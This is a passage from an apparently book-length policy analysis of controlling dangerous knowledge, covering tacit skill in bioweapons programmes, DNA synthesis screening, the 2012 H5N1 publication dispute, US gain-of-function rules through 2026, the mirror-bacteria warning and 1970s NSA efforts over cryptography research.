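Secrecy makes learning even harder. To avoid detection, the managers of a covert programme restrict who may talk to whom, but members acquire skill through conversation and shared work. Kantrowitz thought that secrecy corrupted military research over decades. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the harm starts at once, because most covert programmes begin with little relevant expertise and are then managed in a way that makes it hard to gain.

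### The charge that policy looks in the wrong place

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, apply this view of skill to the newer field of synthetic biology, which aims to make biology easier to engineer. The field's founders sometimes predicted that almost anyone would be able to do it, and officials and security experts naturally concluded that terrorists would too.

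The three social scientists, then at King's College London, describe five "myths" behind that fear. The first is that the field is removing the need for skill. The others are that amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools, that cheap DNA makes dangerous agents easier to create, that people could use the field to design radically new pathogens, and that terrorists want biological weapons to kill very large numbers of people. By "myth" they mean a misleading assumption that people repeat without checking, and they do not deny that there is a threat.

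Scientists at a workshop compared the field with aircraft manufacture. Engineers build planes from well-understood standard parts, but an ordinary person with a parts catalogue still cannot build an airliner. Standardisation removes some craft work but can create a need for new skills elsewhere.

A companion paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014), names six influential reports on biosecurity and synthetic biology and finds that none of them contains the term "tacit knowledge". It also notes that Jonathan Tucker, a well-known weapons expert, had 96 citations for a 2006 article on the threat but five for a 2011 article discussing tacit knowledge. The comparison is a little unfair because the first article had five more years to collect citations, but the gap is large.

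Marris and colleagues think institutions have reasons to ignore tacit knowledge. Promoters of synthetic biology want the field to look revolutionary, and people who manage biological risks have jobs that depend on those risks. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and a critic could make the same argument about scholars who study tacit knowledge, since they benefit if policymakers think it is decisive.

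Their evidence comes from years of attending scientific and policy meetings, a document review, and a one-day workshop with 23 participants. This is good evidence about how officials talk, but much weaker evidence about what a determined group could do in a laboratory. On that question, they rely on the difficulties that professionals and students have had, and on historical cases like the two above.

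### Can know-how be written down after all?

The best reply accepts that tacit knowledge matters but argues that it is becoming easier to spread. Revill and Jefferson find that changes in science and technology, particularly in information and communications, have partly eroded tacit knowledge. They also warn that ignoring what remains of it distorts our view of the threat. Jefferson is one of the three critics of the "myths", so the two sides are closer than the word "myths" suggests.

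How much erodes depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. Jefferson and colleagues use a classification with three kinds:

- "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so.
- Bodily skill comes from practice.
- Collective knowledge comes from specialists working together.

Videos and online discussions can convey much of the first kind. They can show a learner what bodily skill looks like, but they don't let a teacher see what the learner is doing wrong. They help least with the third kind. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* defends the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier, and stresses the muscle memory and sense memory that people acquire from a mentor at the bench.

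Officials have taken seriously the possibility that tacit knowledge is becoming less of a barrier. A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, quoted by Marris and colleagues, suggested that online communities help to transfer this knowledge and that kits let less skilled people do work that once needed training. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye went further, calling synthetic biology an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

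Commercial services, by contrast, sell customers the result of a skill without teaching it, so the customers may never need to learn it. This shortens the chain of steps, which helps weak actors most. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that machines and services seldom cover a whole task. Some users get better results than others from the same equipment, so the equipment cannot supply all the necessary skill.

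Some people now think the barrier has fallen. 80,000 Hours titled one segment of an interview with Richard Moulange about AI and biological risk "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". The interview also discusses viruses that AI helped to design, which infect bacteria, not people. The most unusual differed by about 7 percent from anything known in nature. But Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that elite scientists with excellent laboratories made the viruses of this kind described in *Science* in August 2026. Their work shows that AI can do part of the design, but not that it can give a novice skill at the bench. Laboratory trials with novices test that more directly.

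Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI advice can close the gap, because a person without basic training cannot tell whether the advice is right and, even if it is, must still acquire the skill. Her objection is strongest for complete beginners, since someone with a few years of training can check much of what a human or AI tutor says.

### How few cases there are

Both sides argue from few examples. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares five programmes, and her best evidence comes from interviews between 2008 and 2012 with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. The scientists knew what had gone wrong, but they were recalling events from decades earlier, and experts usually think their own expertise is important.

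The record is also old. All five programmes in the table ended before laboratories could routinely order long pieces of DNA or watch a technique on video, so those who predict erosion can argue that the record no longer applies. But they cannot point to a successful attack. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, says that terrorists and lone individuals have often attempted biological attacks, with limited success. Guerra notes that almost all modern attacks used agents that do not spread from person to person, so the record contains little about the contagious weapons that worry her most.

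The historical evidence shows that a published paper is not a recipe anyone can follow, but it doesn't show that papers are useless to an attacker. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes restrictions on publication, but her account implies that written results help skilled people more than unskilled ones, and a state with an experienced team might save years by reading the right paper. The third of the four conditions for control, that lack of the information is what holds someone back, will usually fail for a beginner but may sometimes hold for an expert.

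### Why germs are harder to control than plutonium

If skill is the barrier to biological weapons, controlling materials could add a second, but this is much harder than it is for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors have two main materials to count, whereas many bacteria, viruses and toxins could serve as weapons, and many of them exist in nature. Accounting also works less well than it does for plutonium, because living cultures grow. An inspector who finds the right quantity in a freezer cannot rule out that someone took a sample.

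Governments nevertheless control access to some pathogens. American law requires laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins to register, and the FBI checks anyone who will have access to them. These rules limit who can handle registered stocks, but they do not control the same organisms in the wild. A list can also miss an organism that becomes dangerous only in a particular setting or after a particular change.

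Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that a White House policy of July 2026 replaced research oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on the possible consequences of the work. The policy covers which research may go ahead and is separate from the access rules on who may hold an organism.

### Screening orders for DNA

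The other main control applies to synthetic DNA. Laboratories often order the sequences they need from a company. To *screen* an order, the company compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This adds a check between downloading a digital sequence, which anyone may be able to do, and obtaining the physical molecule.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the following years, private organisations developed screening software that companies used voluntarily. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding in an April 2024 framework, and a May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise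 or replace that framework.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that approved software has authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. After a violation, the researcher's institution can lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

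The policy takes effect in phases and comes fully into force in October 2027. It binds people who take federal money but does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. As of late 2026, no US law requires screening for them, so a supplier that serves only private customers can legally ignore the policy. A future president can also change it.

Bills in Congress aim to close that gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, that would make screening mandatory for every provider selling to American customers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine the best parts of two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as still in committee. Any bill not passed before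 the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. The signatories of GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), who include life scientists and former White House officials, also support such a law.

The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) gives American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, because the policy covers only new ones and encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but does not require it. She also noted that synthesis is only one way to alter DNA, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

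The policy is also limited to the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign companies will want to sell in the American market.

Screening is a control on materials, but it depends partly on secrecy. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) add the goal of "strategic ambiguity", which means that public information should not make it easy for a bad actor to work out which suppliers might approve a dangerous order. But customers and legislators need to know which suppliers are careless in order to put pressure on them. A sensible compromise is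 to test suppliers confidentially and share the results with the supplier and the regulator.

### Lone attackers and states

A RAND Corporation report led by Steph Guerra and published in August 2026 (RRA4999-1) separates attackers whom governments can block from those whom they must deter. Guerra restated parts of the report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the next month. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the argument.

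The RAND team considered only extreme events, at least about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. It sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose science nearly equals America's. A poorly trained individual needs outside help with both information and materials, so denying either may be enough. A state has its own scientists and laboratories and can mostly do without that help, but others can retaliate against its territory, population and government. RAND therefore proposes nine overlapping defences, some to restrict information or materials, some to detect signs of misuse, and some to discourage attackers.

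Aum Shinrikyo falls between these extremes. ScholarPeer reports that RAND regards ideologically driven groups as fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, which fits a cult that attacked its own country's capital. Police pressure would have worked better against it than threats of retaliation.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that RAND may be giving up too soon on disrupting state programmes. She argues that export controls force a covert programme to assemble mismatched equipment from many sources, which exposes gaps in its knowledge and can delay or even stop it. She also wants on-site inspections added to the Biological Weapons Convention, because preparing for an inspector interrupts the work even if the inspector finds nothing. Neither measure would reliably stop a government as determined as the Soviet one, but both could make its programme slower and more expensive, as safeguards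 do for nuclear weapons.

Deterrence also requires some openness. Guerra argues that attackers may hold back if they expect investigators to trace an engineered virus to its source, or if they expect doctors to contain an outbreak before it achieves much. The second effect depends on governments showing publicly how well they respond, for example by helping to stop natural outbreaks abroad. But public discussion of defences can also reveal where they are weak, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A government could show how fast it can produce a vaccine without mentioning the diseases it has no vaccine for, but scientists who want funding for those vaccines will have good reasons to mention those diseases.

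## What biologists should publish: the 2012 bird flu papers and the mirror bacteria warning

The history of biological weapons programmes suggests that scientific papers help trained people more than beginners. In late 2011 the US government had to decide whether two papers on bird flu would help trained people too much. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each found that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. The virus normally spreads among birds and seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

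The dispute ended with publication and convinced many officials that a finished manuscript is the wrong stage at which to try to control dangerous knowledge. US policy has since concentrated on which experiments to fund.

### From redaction to publication

Fouchier and Kawaoka sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. The board is an independent committee that advises the government but cannot give orders to journals. In December 2011 it recommended withholding key details because someone might use them to create and release a very dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, a report by the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service. The board still wanted the world to know that H5N1 could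 become contagious among mammals, so it accepted the idea hazard in order to warn health officials and tried to contain the data hazard.

The general finding was already public, because Fouchier had presented it at a scientific conference in Malta in September. Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, a timeline of the dispute, lists two magazine articles from the same month. *Scientific American* treated the work as a public health matter, while *New Scientist* stressed how easily someone could engineer a pandemic.

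In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a two-day meeting of 22 experts in Geneva. They disagreed with the American board and thought it better to delay both papers and publish them in full than to rush out partial versions, UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reports. The meeting also extended flu researchers' existing voluntary halt on this kind of experiment. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) records that the 22 included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had funded them, so the consensus carries less weight than it might.

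In Geneva the two scientists also presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and afterwards they revised their manuscripts. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to read the new versions, and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific corrections. The US government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

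Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. European rules on dual-use exports cover technical information as well as goods, and Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export. Fouchier objected that the rules exempt basic research, but he applied for a licence and got one in April. His employer then challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper needs a licence.

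### What the board disagreed about

The majority and the minority on the NSABB shared most of their principles. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the report of the March meeting, supports unrestricted publication except for information that people could directly misuse to cause significant harm in the near term, and information so dangerous that no benefit could justify releasing it.

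The board members disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper met that standard. The majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, and would have wanted to reconsider if one had. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus, and that someone could misuse it soon. Even with both full manuscripts, advice from flu specialists and the authors in the room, a third of the members disagreed with the rest about what the experiment had produced.

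They also disagreed about the benefits. Health agencies take samples from birds, pigs and people to see how flu viruses are changing. The majority thought that agencies could use the findings to recognise the more dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to develop and whether to enlarge their stockpiles. The dissenters answered that a virus may not evolve in nature as it does in a laboratory, so people looking for these particular changes might miss more important ones. They added that surveillance was too weak to catch a contagious strain before it spread. That objection was fair in 2012, but it would weaken if countries improved their surveillance, because the published results would still be available.

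The majority also had a diplomatic reason. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information, and some countries where H5N1 was common might conclude that the United States was keeping useful results from them.

The obvious compromise was to publish a redacted paper and give the full version to people who needed it for public health. Nobody had a system for doing this. All 18 voting members thought one was badly needed, but somebody would have to decide who qualified, and legal questions remained unresolved. The risk of a leak would also grow with every laboratory that received the details, but limiting them to fewer laboratories would leave out those in the countries most likely to see the first cases.

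### Redaction against the four conditions

Controlling information is justified only if the information would help someone do serious harm, it is what that person still needs to do it, it is not already available or about to be, and the harm prevented outweighs the drawbacks of control.

A lethal flu that spread easily could kill millions of people, a potential harm as large as any in biology. The board split over whether these papers would help anyone cause that harm.

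The second condition was weak. The details were still private, but the general result was public, and the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. Two laboratories had reached similar findings at about the same time, which suggests that a third could have done so. Redaction would have kept the details secret only for a time, perhaps a few years.

Withholding the details would have held back only some people. A beginner could not have used them without years of training, and a state with good virologists could probably have repeated the research without them. Redaction would have most hindered people in between, such as a trained virologist with access to a laboratory but without the time or money for an original project. Such people exist, but the public report does not estimate how many there are or how likely they are to attack anyone. The classified briefing may have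 covered them.

Redaction was harmful mainly because there was no trusted way to send the details to health agencies. With one, a redacted paper would have sacrificed little, and the dissenters' case would have been much stronger. Without one, the board had to either release the details to everyone or limit them to very few people. The 12 members who voted to publish made a reasonable choice, though their vote reflected the poor alternatives as much as the safety of the paper.

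### Stopping the experiment instead

Drawing on its own difficulties, the NSABB advised the government to identify and manage such problems early in the research. By the time a manuscript is ready for publication, colleagues, referees and students have already seen the findings, and the researchers have built their careers around them.

Secrecy about results also does nothing to prevent accidents, since a virus can escape from a laboratory whether or not anyone publishes a paper about it. Critics of these experiments came to worry about accidents at least as much as about terrorism. The government can also control funding more easily than publication. An American official who wants to stop a paper faces the constitutional presumption against prior restraint, as in the *Progressive* case, but a funding agency can decline to pay for an experiment.

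| | Redact the paper | Don't do the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What officials know when they decide | The actual result | A forecast of the result |
| Risk of a laboratory accident | Unchanged | Removed |
| What defenders lose | Some details, unless they get access | The whole finding |
| Who can get around the decision | Anyone who leaks or repeats the work | Scientists with other funding, or in other countries |

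The first row is the hardest problem for people who favour early control. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will show, which is why they run it. A board that struggled to agree on the danger of a finished paper would have had even less information from a two-page proposal. Early control therefore works best for experiments meant to make a pathogen more dangerous, because the danger is clear from the proposal.

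### American rules from 2012 to 2025

The first US policy of this kind, issued in March 2012 just before the board's second vote, required federal agencies to look for dual-use risks in research they already funded and in new proposals. In February 2013, a month after flu researchers ended their voluntary halt, the government released two more documents, on research with certain pathogens and toxins, including H5N1 (Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

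*Gain-of-function* experiments give a pathogen new abilities. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding many of these experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that the NIH lifted this ban in December 2017 and added a stage of review for risky proposals. The COVID-19 pandemic renewed the argument over this research, partly because the United States had funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. A May 2024 policy required special review for a wider range of experiments, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it was narrower than a draft that had worried many scientists.

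The 2024 policy pleased people on both sides. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus, and Gronvall was largely optimistic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in *The New York Times*. Lipsitch's main complaint was that the government would not tell the public much about the risky projects it reviewed.

The policy lasted a year, until President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The NIH ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. Lipsitch again cautiously supported the order, but several experts thought it was worded so broadly that it could stop useful, low-risk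 research (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health).

### The ban of July 2026

The replacement took more than fourteen months. The United States Government's policy (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. It prohibits federal funding for a whole class of experiments, whereas earlier policies had required extra review.

Research falls into the prohibited class if it meets two tests. It must aim at, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Under the policy's definition, those consequences "could include an information hazard", so officials may now refuse to fund an experiment partly because its results would be dangerous to know. The policy doesn't define "information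 hazard" or explain how to measure one.

A project that might produce one of the seven outcomes goes to a new independent review body, which must confirm that the project is not in the prohibited class. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, wrote that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition, scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that violate the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

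The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "could consider" stricter review for risky papers, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a country or organisation of concern, even when it designs new biological agents. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will only convene a group to monitor developments in the combined use of biology and AI. The government has therefore put its strongest control on laboratory work and left designs mostly unrestricted. That makes sense if attackers mainly lack skill and materials, but much less sense if they lack a good design.

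Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would have come up for review under the new policy, and the government would probably have refused to pay for them. A scientist in Europe with European funding could do the same work, though, and would still have to decide whether to publish it.

### Objections to the ban

Even supporters of regulation find the policy hard to interpret. Lipsitch said that "the error bars" for how officials could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The policy bans projects that pose a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and only requires review for those with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but it doesn't quantify either phrase. It also gives agencies 180 days to issue their guidance in one passage and 120 in another.

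The earlier suspension shows what can happen when the definition is loose. The NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly. Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Whatever officials intended, the list of paused projects shows that such a chill is possible.

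Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease. Safer laboratories would reduce the risk of an accident, but they would not make the published results harder to misuse. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another committee would fill. Bhattacharya's remark gives part of the answer, since an agency that has chosen a project is a poor judge of its dangers.

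The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. The review body was due in October and the agencies' guidance in November, and universities had until January 2027 to set up review committees. Projects the NIH had already flagged were to stay paused until it set its requirements (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The NIH had also proposed new laboratory safety rules for all biohazards and took public comments on them until 19 October. The funding ban does not apply to scientists who work entirely with private money, and the government says stopping them would take a new law.

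### A warning before the fact

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* to try to prevent an experiment that nobody could yet do, whereas the bird flu experts had argued about one that was already finished. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) is about *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

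Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

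Some of them had hoped to build such an organism themselves, and most had at first doubted that it could be very dangerous. Governments had also funded the work. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, to projects that aimed to construct mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They also wanted to keep people from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They wanted anyone who tried to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. In Sandberg and Nelson's model of an attack, such extra steps hinder weak actors most. Adamala and colleagues opposed new restrictions on individual mirror molecules,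 which cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs.

### Why they went public

The warning created an attention hazard, because it drew potential attackers' attention to a possible catastrophe that few people had heard of. The article does not discuss this risk directly, but several of its reasons for speaking early bear on it.

The most important reason to publish the mirror bacteria warning was that it would be a long time before anyone could misuse it. An attacker who read the article in 2024 could do nothing with it, but a scientist could drop a project and a funder could refuse a grant the next day. The people most likely to build the first mirror bacterium were also well-meaning researchers who did not know the danger, and keeping quiet could not have stopped them. American physicists had faced the same problem in 1940, when McMillan and Abelson published a step towards plutonium because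 they had not connected it with fission.

Later, in Think Global Health, two of the authors considered malicious use. They found it hard to imagine why anyone would want a weapon that would harm its users as much as its targets, but thought an extremist group trying to do as much damage as possible might. Such a group, they added, would still need enormous resources and expertise. The idea was already partly known, since other writers had raised the danger and the grants were public.

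These are good reasons, but they justify a general warning better than a detailed one. The authors also released a technical report of about 300 pages on how feasible mirror bacteria are and what harm they might do. Scientists would not have abandoned a promising line of research because of a short article, and critics could not have checked the argument without the details. But an analysis of the obstacles to a technology can also guide people who want to build it. Publishing the details is easier to defend for an organism that is decades away than for one that a good laboratory could make next year.

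### What the warning achieved

The two authors reported in 2025 that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks.

The mirror bacteria warning worked better than Szilard's 1939 attempt to keep fission results secret, but the task was easier. No government needed mirror bacteria to win a war. Only a few scientists had planned to make them, and they gave up little, because chemists can make the useful molecules without the bacteria. Joliot's team would have had to give up priority in a great discovery and perhaps a new source of power.

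The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for certain experiments, including the creation of mirror organisms. The government had paid for such work in 2019. The provision appears only in footnotes, however, and like the rest of the policy, it does not cover purely private laboratories and a later administration can remove it. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网.

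Researchers have also begun to prepare in case prevention fails. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list detection among the open technical questions. In November, Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) described a possible method.

### The critics

John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the warning's 38 authors, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists do not agree on what governments should do about it, and some think a ban is premature.

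The case for waiting is that the technical barriers are very large and the evidence is mostly indirect. Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium infect anything, and Adamala and colleagues call their own analysis "necessarily uncertain". But the usual way to settle the uncertainty would be to make the organism and test it, which is what they want to prevent. As a partial alternative, they propose studying how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules.

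A harder objection is that it is unclear where a ban should begin. Single mirror proteins may become medicines, but a complete set would be most of what is needed to build a mirror organism. Somewhere between the two, useful chemistry becomes a step towards a mirror cell. The two Think Global Health authors admit that nobody yet knows what the rules should be or how to enforce them. A limit set too early could block valuable drugs, while one set too late would leave an attacker only a few steps to complete.

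Delay is also risky, because the warning cannot be withdrawn. The authors expect that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and a malicious reader who has the means by then will still be able to find their article. The benefit of publishing it depends on what governments do in the meantime. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to start now on laws and treaties, which take years to agree, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

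## Codes and software flaws: knowledge that needs no materials

In cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, knowledge is nearly the whole capability. Someone who reads how a new code works needs only a computer and the ability to program it, whereas a scientist who read everything in print about mirror bacteria would still need a laboratory and years of work to make them. Control of information ought therefore to matter more in cryptography than for any bomb or virus, but Bostrom's imagined world of household atomic bombs suggests that it would also be hardest to maintain there. The US government began trying to control cryptographic knowledge in 1977.

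### The letter, the patent and the admiral

In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over an open line. Its principles underlie all modern cryptography, according to Stanford CIS. Until 1976 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had the subject almost to itself in the United States. The agency acknowledged that the two men had worked without classified material, but an internal history declassified in 2009 records that the agency regarded their technique as classified. This position resembled the "born secret" doctrine for nuclear weapons, although no equivalent law covered codes.

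Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) describes a 1977 dispute over cryptography research. Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, warning that papers on cryptography at a planned symposium might expose the society and the speakers to prosecution under the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The symposium went ahead, though professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

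In October of that year the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, one of its professors, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. After public protests, the office withdrew both orders in 1978.

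According to Stanford Magazine, as quoted in a reader's comment on *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014), Inman also sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act, but an NSA history called the bill "dead on arrival". He then turned to persuasion, warning in a 1979 speech that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the agency's work and asking academics for a dialogue.

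The following summer he wrote to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much academic research, about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the widely used RSA code. The NSA thought publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it invited both men to discuss having the agency support their work instead. The foundation funded both projects. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any results that might need classifying and to wait up to sixty days before publishing. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the clause and negotiated different wording. One of its reasons was that it already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

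### Review by invitation

The quarrel led the American Council on Education to set up a nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered and rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers. Its members had no security clearances, so they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

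The plan they recommended in 1981 let authors send a manuscript to the NSA when submitting it to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to comply. Davida, a member, dissented. He thought it too hard to separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

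By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Even by the agency's own standard, very little of this research was dangerous, though the figure leaves out any paper whose author chose not to submit it. The NSA still worried that a single "blockbuster", a breakthrough published before anyone noticed it, could do damage.

Wallerstein doubted that the review scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the subject as well as they did. Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers had similar advantages in 1940, and the war also helped persuade reluctant scientists to cooperate.

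### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

Wallerstein's account is an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 study by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security itself. The panel accepted limits in a few grey areas. One of its tests was that the United States must be the only source of the information, unless the other countries that had it were friendly and guarded it equally well.

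In 1985 President Reagan adopted much the same position in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research would stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security required control, the government would classify the work. This was meant to prevent officials from treating unclassified science as partly secret, as had happened to Davida and Rivest. But the directive left existing statutes in force, including export law.

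### Export limits fail too

Officials could still control encryption products, even if they could not control papers. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Many firms did not want to make one version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, so the rule also held back encryption at home.

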